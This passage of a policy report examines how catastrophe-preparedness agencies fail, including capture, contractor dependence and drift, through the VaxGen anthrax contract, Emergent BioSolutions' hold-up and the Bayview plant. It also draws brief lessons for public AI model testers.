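# How agencies that guard against rare catastrophes fail, and which failures threaten a public AI safety agency

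## What these agencies do and three ways they can fail

A mission agency is a public body, or an office within one, that a government creates to achieve a stated result, for example a stocked reserve or a completed survey. Some of these agencies prepare for disasters that may never come, such as a bioterror attack, an asteroid impact or, since 2023, serious harm from an advanced AI system. American auditors and inspectors have spent two decades recording how the older agencies fall short. The public bodies that test AI models have little history, so these findings are a useful guide to what could go wrong at them.

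### Why preparing for rare catastrophes is an unusual job

An agency that prepares for a smallpox attack doesn't get the weekly evidence a fire service gets about whether its methods work. *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (Fineberg, 2013) lists the reasons why people praise prevention but fail to practise it, beginning with the invisibility of success. In a later lecture, reported by the Epidemiology Monitor, Fineberg explained that successful prevention produces an absence of events, while people count what occurs. For disease, which was Fineberg's subject, death rates across a large population can at least show a trend. There is no such trend for judging a reserve of anthrax vaccine. If no attack comes, the reserve may have deterred one or made no difference.

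Agencies in this position tend to count their own activity instead. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993) argued that city police forces have no real measure of overall success, and that substitutes such as response times and arrest rates almost always measure process. Counts of contracts signed and models tested also measure process.

Feedback is also slow, and for some threats it may not come for decades. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described a tension that organisations face when they have few events to learn from, between agreeing on an interpretation of a rare event and getting it right. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people often respond to such events with wishful thinking, reliance on what they already believed and playing to audiences, though active efforts to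 learn do help. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) called the neglect of rare catastrophic risks "the tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which many users deplete a shared resource. Wiener said in a lecture that societies can overcome the commons problem if they learn from experience, but they can't learn that way about a catastrophe that has never happened.

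The people who benefit from these agencies are unorganised. Everyone gains a little from an asteroid survey, but hardly anyone would pay a lobbyist to defend it, whereas a company with a large supply contract has a strong reason to hire several. Elections may not correct the imbalance. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 of later damage. That estimate was possible because natural disasters are frequent, and it doesn't apply to asteroids or AI.

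Researchers disagree about whether voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief and favoured candidates who promised it. Support held up when respondents had to weigh it against higher taxes, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. This is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's finding, because they measured votes rather than attitudes. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may never hear about prevention spending, whereas relief arrives while the disaster is in the news. A politician who funds a preparedness agency can expect little credit whether voters are indifferent or uninformed, but if they are uninformed, publicity would help.

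Finally, the government is often the only customer. No hospital keeps a large supply of smallpox vaccine, and ASPR, the preparedness and response arm of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), notes that many of the products in the federal reserve are not available anywhere else. A company that makes such a product cannot sell it to someone else if the government stops buying. The government may also have only one company to buy it from.

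### The agencies and their four functions

These agencies buy, store, survey and test. HHS buys and stores supplies for medical emergencies. It buys mainly through Project BioShield, which Congress enacted in 2004 to purchase countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and similar products) against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats while companies are still developing them. ASPR awards the contracts. According to an archived ASPR page, BARDA, the HHS authority that funds advanced development of countermeasures, also buys some of them with BioShield money.

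*Project BioShield*, a 2007 report by Congress's policy research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes the original bargain. The government promised, up to eight years before it expected delivery, to buy a fixed quantity of a product at a fixed price, and paid only when the product arrived and met the specification. This removed the market risk that a finished product would find no buyer, but left the company with the development risk that the product would never work.

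Purchases go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines, vaccines and medical supplies for emergencies. Congress ordered its creation in 1999, and ASPR has run it since 2018 (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023, *The Strategic National Stockpile*).

NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office coordinates the search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets that come within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* found that the office had one full-time federal employee, who oversaw fewer than ten part-time contributors.

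Two government bodies, one American and one British, do the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and serving as industry's main point of contact in government. The body was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The page uses a newer name because a White House executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. This report calls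 the body CAISI throughout.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reported a further £120 million in the October budget. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines an AI model before the developer releases it. The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

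Each function can fail in different ways. A buyer can choose the wrong product, pay too much or receive nothing. The requirement, which is the official statement of which product the stockpile needs and how much of it, matters a lot because if only one product can meet it, the seller is in effect already chosen. These failures are usually discovered, because a delivery date is missed or an auditor compares prices.

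A warehouse that was adequate five years ago may no longer be, because medicines expire and threats change, yet it looks the same from outside. Regular review guards against this, but the reviews can also lapse without outsiders noticing. Kuiken and Gottron record that the group of agencies responsible for reviewing the stockpile's contents each year did not do so for fiscal years 2017, 2018 or 2019.

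A survey is the easiest of the four to judge. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids above a given size exist and count how many they have found. The share they have found is called the survey completeness, and it lets them see a shortfall years before it could matter. NASA missed its 2020 deadline for finding the larger asteroids, as expected, which suggests that measuring a shortfall well does not by itself bring the money to fix it.

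Testing is the hardest to judge. Testers examine somebody else's product on a schedule they don't set, and they produce an opinion about danger rather than something countable like a dose or a catalogue entry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Those findings are valuable, but the number of vulnerabilities the testers missed is unknown. If testers got worse access next year, they might report fewer problems, which could be mistaken for a sign that the models were safer.

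### Capture, contractor dependence and drift

Capture occurs when a company or industry, through its own efforts, steers an agency's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own interests. This definition adapts one in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) that was meant for regulators. It also applies to agencies that buy stockpiles, where suppliers want sales instead of convenient rules. The industry's efforts are the most important part of the definition, because a company can also benefit greatly from an agency's decision when officials made a mistake, or when the decision was right and some company had to get the contract.

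Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused much of the shift. Defining the public interest is usually the hardest part. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggested using the purpose that legislators wrote into the statute. This suits mission agencies well because they already have a stated result to achieve.

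Capture also varies in degree. When it is weak, the public still benefits from the agency, but less than it should. Firms can also use capture to weaken rules or enforcement rather than to gain more business. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, and the equivalent for an AI tester would be gentler tests. A subtler form is cultural: officials who deal with an industry every day come to see its problems as the industry does. Under the definition, this counts as capture only if the firms set out to cause it.

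Contractor dependence means that an agency cannot do its job, or cannot judge whether the job is done, without a particular outside firm. It can arise without any lobbying, through sensible decisions that each make it a little easier to buy from the same firm again than from anyone else. The danger is hold-up, the bargaining power that one side gains once the other has made investments that it cannot move to another partner. The firm can also be the weaker side, as when it has built a factory for a vaccine that has only one buyer. An AI developer that decides whether a public agency can test its model has the same kind of power over the agency, even if it is not a paid contractor.

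An agency drifts when it moves away from its founding purpose. This can happen through loss of priority, when the work remains an official duty but the parent body diverts resources to other work, or through change of mandate, when ministers or legislators rewrite the purpose.

A failure that looks like one of these may instead have a more ordinary explanation. It may be due to underfunding, where the legislature set a task but never provided the money for it, or to honest error, where a reasonable judgement turned out to be wrong.

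### One missed target, five explanations

Suppose a legislature creates a Flood Pump Office and directs it to hold 1,000 large mobile pumps within ten years. At the planned price of $100,000 a pump, the job should cost $100 million. After ten years the office has 400 working pumps. An investigator could start with the accounts, which would narrow the possible explanations for the shortfall, and then look for evidence to distinguish between those that remain.

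| Explanation | In the accounts | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | $100 million spent on 400 pumps at $250,000 each | The office's engineers recommended a cheaper pump; managers changed the requirement after the maker of the dear one pressed them to |
| Contractor dependence | $100 million spent on 400 pumps at $250,000 each | Officials objected to the price and looked for another maker, but their depots and hoses fit only this maker's pumps |
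| Drift (loss of priority) | $40 million spent on 400 pumps at $100,000 each | The parent ministry had the other $60 million and spent it on programmes that it cared about more |
| Plain underfunding | $40 million spent on 400 pumps at $100,000 each | The office and the ministry both asked for $100 million; the legislature granted $40 million |
| Honest error | $100 million spent on 1,000 pumps, of which 600 have seized up | Staff relied on the best estimate of how long the seals would last, and changed the specification when they learned better |

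An office's invoices would look the same whether it was captured by the maker or dependent on it. To tell the two apart, the investigator would ask what the office would do if a second maker offered a good pump at the old price. A dependent office would want to switch but struggle to, while a captured one would be able to switch but find reasons not to. The investigator would also check dates, because the maker may have lobbied years earlier for the special hose fitting that now locks the office in, in which case capture led to the dependence.

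Loss of priority and plain underfunding are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, since a ministry that ranks pumps low may never request the money at all. If the office asks for $100 million, the ministry requests only $40 million, and the legislature grants that in full, the legislature's records will show no shortfall. Internal budget requests and the budgets of neighbouring programmes over the same years can help distinguish the two failures. If the other programmes' budgets grew while the pump budget stayed flat, the ministry chose to put those programmes first. If all the budgets shrank together, underfunding is the better explanation.

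The table would not show the other form of drift, because the office would not miss a target. If the legislature amended the law in year six to make the office's purpose promoting pump exports, the office might easily meet its new goal with 400 pumps in store. Only a comparison with the founding law would reveal the change. Elected legislators are entitled to change their minds, so the comparison would show only that the purpose changed, not whether it should have.

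Officials usually blame honest error, and often they are right. But honest errors should not all favour the same company, and the people who make them should correct them once they learn the facts. If an office kept buying pumps with the bad seals for four years after its own mechanics reported the problem, honest error would not explain those four years.

Real cases combine these failures. An underfunded office loses the engineers who could have tested the pumps, so it has to rely on what the maker tells it. When that is the only evidence, the maker can more easily influence the next requirement. An investigator can still ask which problem came first and which caused most of the damage.

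### What the cases can support

Apart from UK AISI, the agencies are American, partly because US inspectors general and congressional researchers publish their findings. The older cases are an $878 million anthrax vaccine contract that HHS cancelled in 2006, the stockpile's reliance on the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, and the asteroid deadline. They are included because official reviewers documented a failure in each. They can show step by step how an agency fails, but not how often agencies fail, because they aren't a random sample and a preparedness agency that did its job would have left far fewer documents to study.

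Claims of capture also need particular care. Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose it far too readily, and that much of the research relies on good stories instead of rigorous evidence. A supplier's lobbyists, large contract and poor result can easily suggest capture without proving it.

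## Buying a vaccine before it existed: the first BioShield contract

HHS awarded its first Project BioShield contract, worth $878 million, for an anthrax vaccine. It cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received a dose. The contract's terms help explain the failure, because they appealed mainly to companies with little to lose.

### A promise to buy

A government that wants a medicine with no commercial market can subsidise its development, which Larsen (2021), in *Project Bioshield 2006-2016*, calls a push incentive. It can also offer a reward for the finished product, which is a pull incentive. BioShield originally relied almost entirely on pull incentives.

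A company that started work on a vaccine in 2004 needed to believe that the government would still have the money to buy it years later. Congress normally votes money one year at a time, but in October 2003 it made an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion to fund BioShield for the next ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government could commit up to $890 million of this in fiscal year 2004 and a total of $3.418 billion by the end of fiscal year 2008. The remaining $2.175 billion became available in 2009. But later Congresses could still take the money back, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, they cancelled or transferred $2.291 billion, more than a third of the fund.

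A purchase went through five steps:

1. The Department of Homeland Security determined that an agent such as anthrax was a material threat to the nation.
2. HHS estimated the harm an attack would do, checked whether an effective countermeasure already existed, and set the requirement.
3. The secretaries of the two departments asked for the president's approval to spend BioShield money.
4. HHS chose a company and signed a fixed-price contract.
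5. The company finished developing the product and delivered it, and HHS then paid. If the company missed its deadline, HHS could cancel and pay nothing.

The law allowed one exception to payment on delivery. HHS could advance up to 10 percent of a contract's value if the secretary thought the project needed the money to succeed.

### From award to termination

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, made by Emergent BioSolutions (then called BioPort). It required six doses over 18 months and a booster every year. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the government wanted something quicker. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal research funder, began paying two companies to develop a vaccine from a single purified anthrax protein, meant to work in no more than three doses.

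One of the companies was Avecia, of Manchester, England. The other was VaxGen, a small Californian firm that had never produced an approved therapy, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. NIAID reimbursed the companies' costs, and it backed two because vaccine candidates often fail. By 2004 VaxGen was running late, and NIAID had twice extended VaxGen's first contract, partly because of problems with stability, or how well the vaccine keeps its strength in storage. A second NIAID contract, for further stability tests and a mid-stage, phase 2 human trial, had two years left.

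On November 4, 2004, before the results were in, HHS awarded VaxGen an $877.5 million contract for 75 million doses, enough for 25 million people. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years. The price was $11.70 a dose, less than half the $24.27 HHS soon agreed to pay for BioThrax, which it bought as a stopgap.

In 2005 a human trial revealed a problem with the new vaccine's potency. VaxGen eventually found that it lost strength within a few months because the anthrax protein reacted with an ingredient added to boost the immune response. In May 2006 HHS moved the deadline for the first deliveries to November 2008. It also required another animal study and another phase 2 trial, and offered no money for either. *New anthrax vaccine for US stockpile to be delayed* (CIDRAP News, 2006) reports that VaxGen's president called this the greatest challenge the project had faced.

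On November 3, 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked the new trial because it feared the vaccine would weaken during the study. HHS gave VaxGen until December 18 to start the trial. VaxGen took new data to the FDA on December 13, but the FDA judged them insufficient, and HHS terminated the contract for default on December 19, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

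VaxGen had spent more than $175 million on the vaccine, and within weeks it announced it would cut half its workforce. Its spokesman told the trade newspaper BioWorld that HHS had added the delivery timetable "at the 11th hour" and that a company of VaxGen's size could not argue. John Clerici, a lawyer who advised vaccine makers, told BioWorld that the failure was VaxGen's alone and showed why BioShield paid only for products that were ready. Clerici had a point, since the government owed nothing for doses it never received, but the government had lost two years and still had only the old anthrax vaccine in its stockpile.

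### What the auditors found

*Project Bioshield: Actions Needed to Avoid Repeating Past Problems* (2007) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From June to August 2007, GAO staff interviewed officials at HHS and its agencies, reviewed their documents, visited VaxGen and Avecia, and consulted a small group of experts in vaccine manufacturing. Much of the evidence is therefore the recollection of people who knew how the contract had ended and had reasons to blame one another. The contracts and meeting minutes support some of the main points.

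GAO found three causes. One was that ASPR awarded the contract too early and set unrealistic deadlines. VaxGen was at least a year from finishing its phase 2 trial, and NIAID officials told GAO they had thought it was too soon to buy. Industry experts called the timetable nearly impossible for any company. The award also disrupted VaxGen's remaining work, because NIAID then cancelled several later milestones in its own contract to free money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet.

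ASPR officials told GAO they had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success. They had no objective way to measure how mature the vaccine was, so GAO called this a subjective assessment. A key VaxGen official told GAO that the company's own estimate was 10 to 15 percent. The industry experts said a vaccine at that stage usually has about a 30 percent chance of success and needs another five to eight years. ASPR later rated the vaccine on a standard scale of technological maturity, and the rating was the same at termination as before the award.

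HHS disputed the finding in written comments dated October 4, 2007. It said that it had chosen VaxGen from four bidders after a technical evaluation, and that companies that answered an earlier enquiry had indicated that the timetable was achievable. Those companies might have hoped to win the contract, so their assurances are weak evidence. HHS also argued that the urgency after 2001 justified the risk. GAO replied that ASPR had three years to weigh the problems before November 2004. Later in October 2007, however, Gerald Parker, a senior ASPR official, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that the agency had been contracting too early, according to Government Executive's *Vaccine problems, plans scrutinized during Senate hearing*.

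The next cause was VaxGen itself, which accepted terms it knew it would probably fail to meet. Its staff never exceeded 120, it lacked experts in vaccine stability, and its chief scientist left during the phase 2 work. It had little money of its own, and ASPR did not grant its request for the advance payment the law allowed. NIAID officials said they had offered to pay for outside experts and VaxGen declined. VaxGen officials said NIAID had refused to fund the work those experts recommended. GAO reported both accounts without choosing between them.

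The remaining cause was that nobody knew when the contract was awarded what the FDA would require. The stockpile could accept an unlicensed vaccine if the data were good enough for emergency use, but the FDA first described its general criteria in June 2005, seven months after the award. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30 percent of the way to a licence, and it read the new guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. The contract had a fixed price, so VaxGen had to pay for any extra tests. HHS answered that developers are responsible for keeping in touch with the FDA, and that VaxGen did not ask what data it needed for emergency use until December 2005. VaxGen should have asked sooner, but ASPR had signed a two-year contract whose acceptance test was still undefined.

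GAO did not list lobbying among the causes, although Emergent lobbied against VaxGen, as a later section describes. The audit's findings fit honest error better than capture. When GAO reported, ten months after the termination, the HHS bodies involved had not completed a formal lessons-learned exercise. HHS pointed instead to new strategy documents and industry workshops. GAO recommended that HHS state all critical requirements at the start of future purchases, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented because HHS had done too little.

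### Who bids on these terms

A simple calculation shows which companies would want such a contract. The price of $877.5 million is real, but the costs here are assumptions. Suppose that a company must spend $300 million on development whether or not the vaccine works, and another $200 million on production if it does. Success brings a profit of $377.5 million and failure a loss of $300 million. If *p* is the chance of success, the company breaks even when

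*p* × 377.5 = (1 − *p*) × 300

which gives *p* = 300 ÷ 677.5, or about 44 percent. A large drug company that would bear the whole loss should stay away unless it thinks its chances are better than that.

Now suppose a small company has only $100 million to lose, and lenders put up the other $200 million of development money. The lenders get their money back without interest if the vaccine works and lose it if the vaccine fails. The company's profit on success is still $377.5 million, but its loss on failure is only $100 million, so it breaks even when the chance of success is 100 ÷ 477.5, or about 21 percent.

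| | Company that bears the whole loss | Company that can lose only $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the vaccine works | $377.5 million | $377.5 million |
| Loss if it fails | $300 million | $100 million |
| Break-even chance of success | 44% | 21% |
| Average result at a 30% chance | Loss of $97 million | Profit of $43 million |

At the 30 percent chance that GAO's experts thought typical, the large company declines and the small one bids. The agency then has to choose among companies that have little to lose, which are also the least able to fix problems with a vaccine. GAO noted that a large manufacturer could put a whole department to work on a stability problem, whereas VaxGen could spare only a few scientists.

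The small company's advantage depends on lenders overestimating its chance of success. Lenders who knew the true chance would demand a share of the winnings large enough to cover their risk, and the break-even point would return to 44 percent. But outsiders may well have known less than the company did. HHS said the plans VaxGen submitted projected success, while a VaxGen official told GAO that the company's own estimate was 10 to 15 percent.

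At 15 percent, even the small company in the example would lose $28 million on average, so limited losses alone may not explain VaxGen's decision. Its officials told GAO that they had counted on ASPR to be flexible about the timetable. If bidders expect to renegotiate a deadline, the ones most willing to make promises they can't keep have an advantage.

Large drug companies did show little interest in BioShield, but the calculation doesn't prove that the payment terms were the reason. GAO also blamed unclear requirements, and a large company usually has safer ways to use its scientists. HHS could have offered more money. At a 30 percent chance of success, the large company in the example would break even at a price of $1.2 billion, or $16 a dose, which is still less than HHS paid for BioThrax. But a higher price would also have attracted more weak companies, so ASPR would still have needed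 a good way to tell strong bidders from weak ones.

### The reforms of December 2006 and their record

President George W. Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act on the day HHS terminated the contract. Congress had passed the act ten days earlier, so it was responding to BioShield's wider troubles rather than to the termination. The act created BARDA, which could support a product before it was ready for a BioShield contract. It also let HHS pay up to half the value of such a contract as the company reached agreed milestones.

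In the example above, suppose HHS pays $150 million as the company reaches milestones, deducts it from the final price, and lets the company keep it if the vaccine later fails. The large company's possible loss falls to $150 million, and the chance of success it needs to break even falls to 28 percent, so it would now bid with a 30 percent chance. The government takes on half of the development risk, and in return it can inspect the work at each milestone and stop paying if it is going badly.

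Government Executive reported in October 2007 that Congress had not yet funded the advanced research that the act called for. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave BARDA $1.05 billion for advanced development and BioShield $850 million, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). HHS bought VaxGen's vaccine while NIAID was still paying to develop it, but many products now go through BARDA's development programme before BioShield buys them.

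VaxGen's failure was unusual among the early contracts. By June 2007 HHS had signed BioShield contracts for five products that still needed development. The other four were a smallpox vaccine, a botulism antitoxin and two antibody treatments for anthrax, and all four later won FDA approval. HHS had signed three of those four contracts before the reforms, so projects could succeed under payment on delivery. But those three contracts were for between 10,000 and 200,000 doses each, while VaxGen's was for 75 million, and HHS had already spent $50 million on horse farms and horse blood for the antitoxin. The companies may also have received help from BARDA later. The comparison suggests that the size and timing of VaxGen's order contributed at least as much to its failure as the payment terms did.

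The programme's later record is much better than its start. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) counts 39 products that BioShield had supported, three of which already had FDA approval when HHS bought them. Of the other 36, 22 had since won approval, two were available under different rules and six were in late-stage development. ASPR does not say what happened to the remaining six. Its 2026 budget document reports five more licences since 2024, including one for a freeze-dried version of the smallpox vaccine.

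These are an agency's own figures, and approval is weaker evidence here than for ordinary medicines. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to anthrax or smallpox, so the FDA often has to rely on animal studies to judge whether a product works. However, doctors have used some BioShield products in real outbreaks, including smallpox products against mpox, a related disease, and an Ebola vaccine and treatment in Africa. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reforms, because the programme gained experience and had more time over the same years.

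BARDA and milestone payments help a company finish a product, but they don't guarantee that anyone will keep buying it. BioShield pays for the first purchases, and the stockpile's own budget is supposed to pay for later ones. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) warns that this budget has not kept pace and that the country may lose products that have no other market. Emergent, which already supplied the old anthrax vaccine, eventually produced the improved one, CYFENDUS.

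## Relying on one supplier: Emergent BioSolutions as contractor

After VaxGen's contract collapsed in 2006, Emergent BioSolutions held the only licence to make anthrax vaccine in the United States. It had acquired the licence from the State of Michigan, along with an ageing plant that the Pentagon had to rescue more than once. In 2020 HHS paid Emergent to keep a different plant, in Baltimore, ready for pandemic work, and the company ruined hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine there. The government had no other supplier of anthrax vaccine, but it went ahead with the Baltimore plant despite warnings from its own inspectors.

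### How hold-up works

Many companies may compete for a contract, but the winner often has to build things that are useful only for that contract. Economists call this asset specificity. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explained how it can turn a contest among many bidders into a relationship between two parties who cannot easily leave. No contract covers every event, so sooner or later the two must renegotiate, and by then other companies can't match the winner's plant and experience.

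Hold-up is the power that one side has at that moment. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, illustrated it with a well-known but much disputed case from the car industry. In 1919 Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. General Motors could then have threatened to stop buying, so it promised to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a price based on Fisher's costs. In 1922 General Motors wanted new body plants beside its own factories, which the contract did not cover. Because General Motors had committed to buying from Fisher, Fisher could resist until General Motors agreed to pay for half of the investment, and Fisher's profits rose.

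Klein argues that a hold-up requires only an event that the contract doesn't cover and a gain large enough to outweigh the damage to a company's reputation, so neither company had to lie for this to happen. The parties usually settle because carrying out the threat would hurt both, so a hold-up may appear as a higher price rather than a stoppage.

The range of possible prices can be wide. Suppose a vaccine plant costs $100 million, lasts long enough to make 10 million doses, and costs $5 a dose to run. A company won't build it unless it expects at least $15 a dose. Once the plant exists, the company could sell it for only $30 million, so it would keep producing at any price above $8. A newcomer would have to build its own plant and spend another $100 million getting a licence, so it would need $25. The price could settle anywhere between $8 and $25, and a buyer that couldn't wait for the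 newcomer might pay even more.

The supply of anthrax vaccine met all the conditions for hold-up. The House Committee on Government Reform's *The Department of Defense Anthrax Vaccine Immunization Program* (2000), written by a subcommittee's majority staff, called the Pentagon and the manufacturer "mutually dependent". The conditions it described gave each side a way to threaten the other.

| Condition | Resulting threat |
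|---|---|
| One company has the only licence | The company can stop production, and the government has no other seller |
| FDA rules require a dedicated facility for this type of vaccine | The government can stop buying, and the company cannot easily use the facility for anything else |
| The Pentagon is by far the largest buyer | The government can withhold orders or refuse to let the company sell doses elsewhere |
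| A new vaccine would take six to eight years | The company can press its demands long before a rival appears |

### From state laboratory to BioPort

The FDA licensed Michigan's public health department to make the anthrax vaccine in 1970. For two decades this was a tiny business, serving mainly veterinarians, laboratory workers and people who handled livestock. The Gulf War of 1991 made the vaccine a military concern, and in December 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered anthrax vaccination for all military personnel. The programme would eventually cover 2.4 million people, at six doses each.

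By then Michigan had decided to sell the only plant, whose operating losses had grown from $0.9 million in 1993 to $6.6 million in 1996. In March 1997 the FDA warned that it might revoke the plant's licences because of persistent quality problems. The Pentagon paid for a renovation, which stopped production in early 1998. That September a new company, BioPort, bought the business for $25 million, according to *Contract Management*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Rodrigues, 1999). BioPort paid only $3.25 million of this in cash. The Pentagon's contracts with the plant since 1988, including options it had not yet used, came to about $112 million.

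Within a year BioPort was running out of money. It asked for an advance payment and a price several times higher, because the plant could make fewer doses than planned, costs had risen, and it had not made the sales it expected to other customers. Rodrigues blamed an overly optimistic business plan. Pentagon auditors thought the proposed price was too high, but according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Contracting for Anthrax Vaccine* (2000), the auditors could not work out from BioPort's accounts what a dose cost to make.

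An Army board nevertheless approved a rescue in July 1999, under a law that allows extra help for contractors essential to national defence. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *BioPort* reported that the price rose from $4.36 to $10.64 a dose, while the order fell from 7.6 million doses to 5.3 million. (A news summary, California Healthline's *ANTHRAX*, put the original price at $2.92. The contract price varied with the quantity, which may explain the difference.) The Pentagon also advanced $18.7 million without interest, which the Inspector General found was more than BioPort had asked for and more than the auditors had recommended.

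In return, the board required BioPort to install a proper cost-accounting system, accept a full-time government official in the plant, and give the government first claim on its assets. BioPort also pledged its FDA licences as security. Williamson calls such arrangements credible commitments, which make it safer for the parties to depend on each other. But the licences were of little use without a working plant, and in November 1999 FDA inspectors found more than 40 deficiencies in the renovated plant.

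GAO's *Contract Management* (2000) records that the Pentagon provided almost $12 million more in February 2000 and returned $7.4 million that BioPort had already repaid. In March it asked BioPort to stop production, to avoid paying for vaccine that the FDA might reject. This cut off the company's income, and the Pentagon then planned still more aid because it needed the production line to stay open.

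The House staff wrote that BioPort's threats to stop production had left the Pentagon unable to resist its demands. But the auditors doubted that the company could carry on without help, so it may have been warning of bankruptcy rather than bluffing. This makes the case a better example of contractor dependence than of greed, because the Pentagon could neither replace the company nor check its price.

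General Motors eventually solved its problem by buying the rest of Fisher Body. The federal government could in principle have bought the Michigan plant for much less than it had committed in contracts. But the plant might not have run better under public ownership, since its losses and its trouble with the FDA both began while the state of Michigan owned it.

### What the price of a dose can prove

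Production recovered, and BioPort became Emergent BioSolutions. According to FDAnews' *Company Delivers 1 Million Doses of Anthrax Vaccine to HHS*, Emergent had supplied HHS with 10 million doses between May 2005 and early 2007. VaxGen's order for 75 million doses had just collapsed, and Emergent's chief executive, Fuad El-Hibri, offered to help replace those doses. Over the next five years, HHS signed contracts with Emergent for 78 million doses.

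| HHS purchase | Doses | Value | Price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in late 2006 | Just over 3 million | About $75 million | Just under $25 |
| September 2007 contract | 18.75 million | $400 million, or up to $448 million with bonuses | $21.33 to $23.89 |
| 2008 contract | 14.5 million | $364 million to $404 million | $25.10 to $27.86 |
| October 2011 contract | 44.75 million | Up to $1.25 billion | Up to $27.93 |

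The 2006 figures come from Emergent BioSolutions. The later ones come from CIDRAP News' *HHS orders 18 million doses of anthrax vaccine* (2007), Scrip's *Emergent extends BioThrax and R&D agreement with US government* and Powers's *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract* (2011). Each price per dose is the contract value divided by the number of doses.

Between 2007 and 2011 the maximum price per dose rose by 17 percent, from almost $24 with all bonuses to about $28, while US consumer prices rose by roughly 9 percent. Comparing the 2011 maximum with the 2007 basic price of about $21 gives a rise of 31 percent, but this overstates the increase because it leaves out the 2007 bonuses.

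The product also changed. Emergent BioSolutions (2007) said that $34 million of the 2007 contract depended on FDA approval of a four-year shelf life, and the top price in the 2008 contract also required that approval. A longer-lasting dose is worth more to a stockpile. If doses lasted three years under the 2007 contract and four under the 2011 contract, the government paid about $7 per dose for each year of shelf life under both.

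The timing doesn't suggest hold-up either. Emergent's next large contract after VaxGen was out of the way was slightly cheaper per dose than the deliveries before it, when the price should have jumped if Emergent had been exploiting its position. The bigger order may have earned a discount, though, and HHS may still have paid far more than the vaccine cost to make. To find out, an investigator would need the company's costs or a bid from a rival that could deliver. VaxGen's $11.70 a dose is not a fair benchmark, because VaxGen never delivered anything at that price.

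The 1999 price rise is stronger evidence of bargaining power. It came during a contract with an agreed price, and the buyer paid because it had no alternative, even though its own auditors objected to the amount requested. But the rise doesn't show that BioPort made an excessive profit, because the old price may have been too low. According to the House staff, neither side knew the cost of production when they agreed on that price.

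### The failure at Bayview

Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore was one of HHS's Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing, which were meant to provide capacity in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived, the government needed factories for vaccines that were still in development. On May 24, 2020, HHS awarded Emergent a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve space at Bayview and two other sites. Emergent separately agreed to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for $482 million and AstraZeneca's for $174 million.

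HHS had reason to worry. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reports that on April 1, almost eight weeks before the award, a BARDA analysis found "substantial evidence" that Bayview was breaking federal manufacturing rules. Later that month, FDA inspectors found untrained staff and weak protection against contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Another BARDA audit that summer found three critical problems, yet in July HHS added $30 million to reserve more space. Emergent began commercial production for AstraZeneca the same month, before correcting all the faults.

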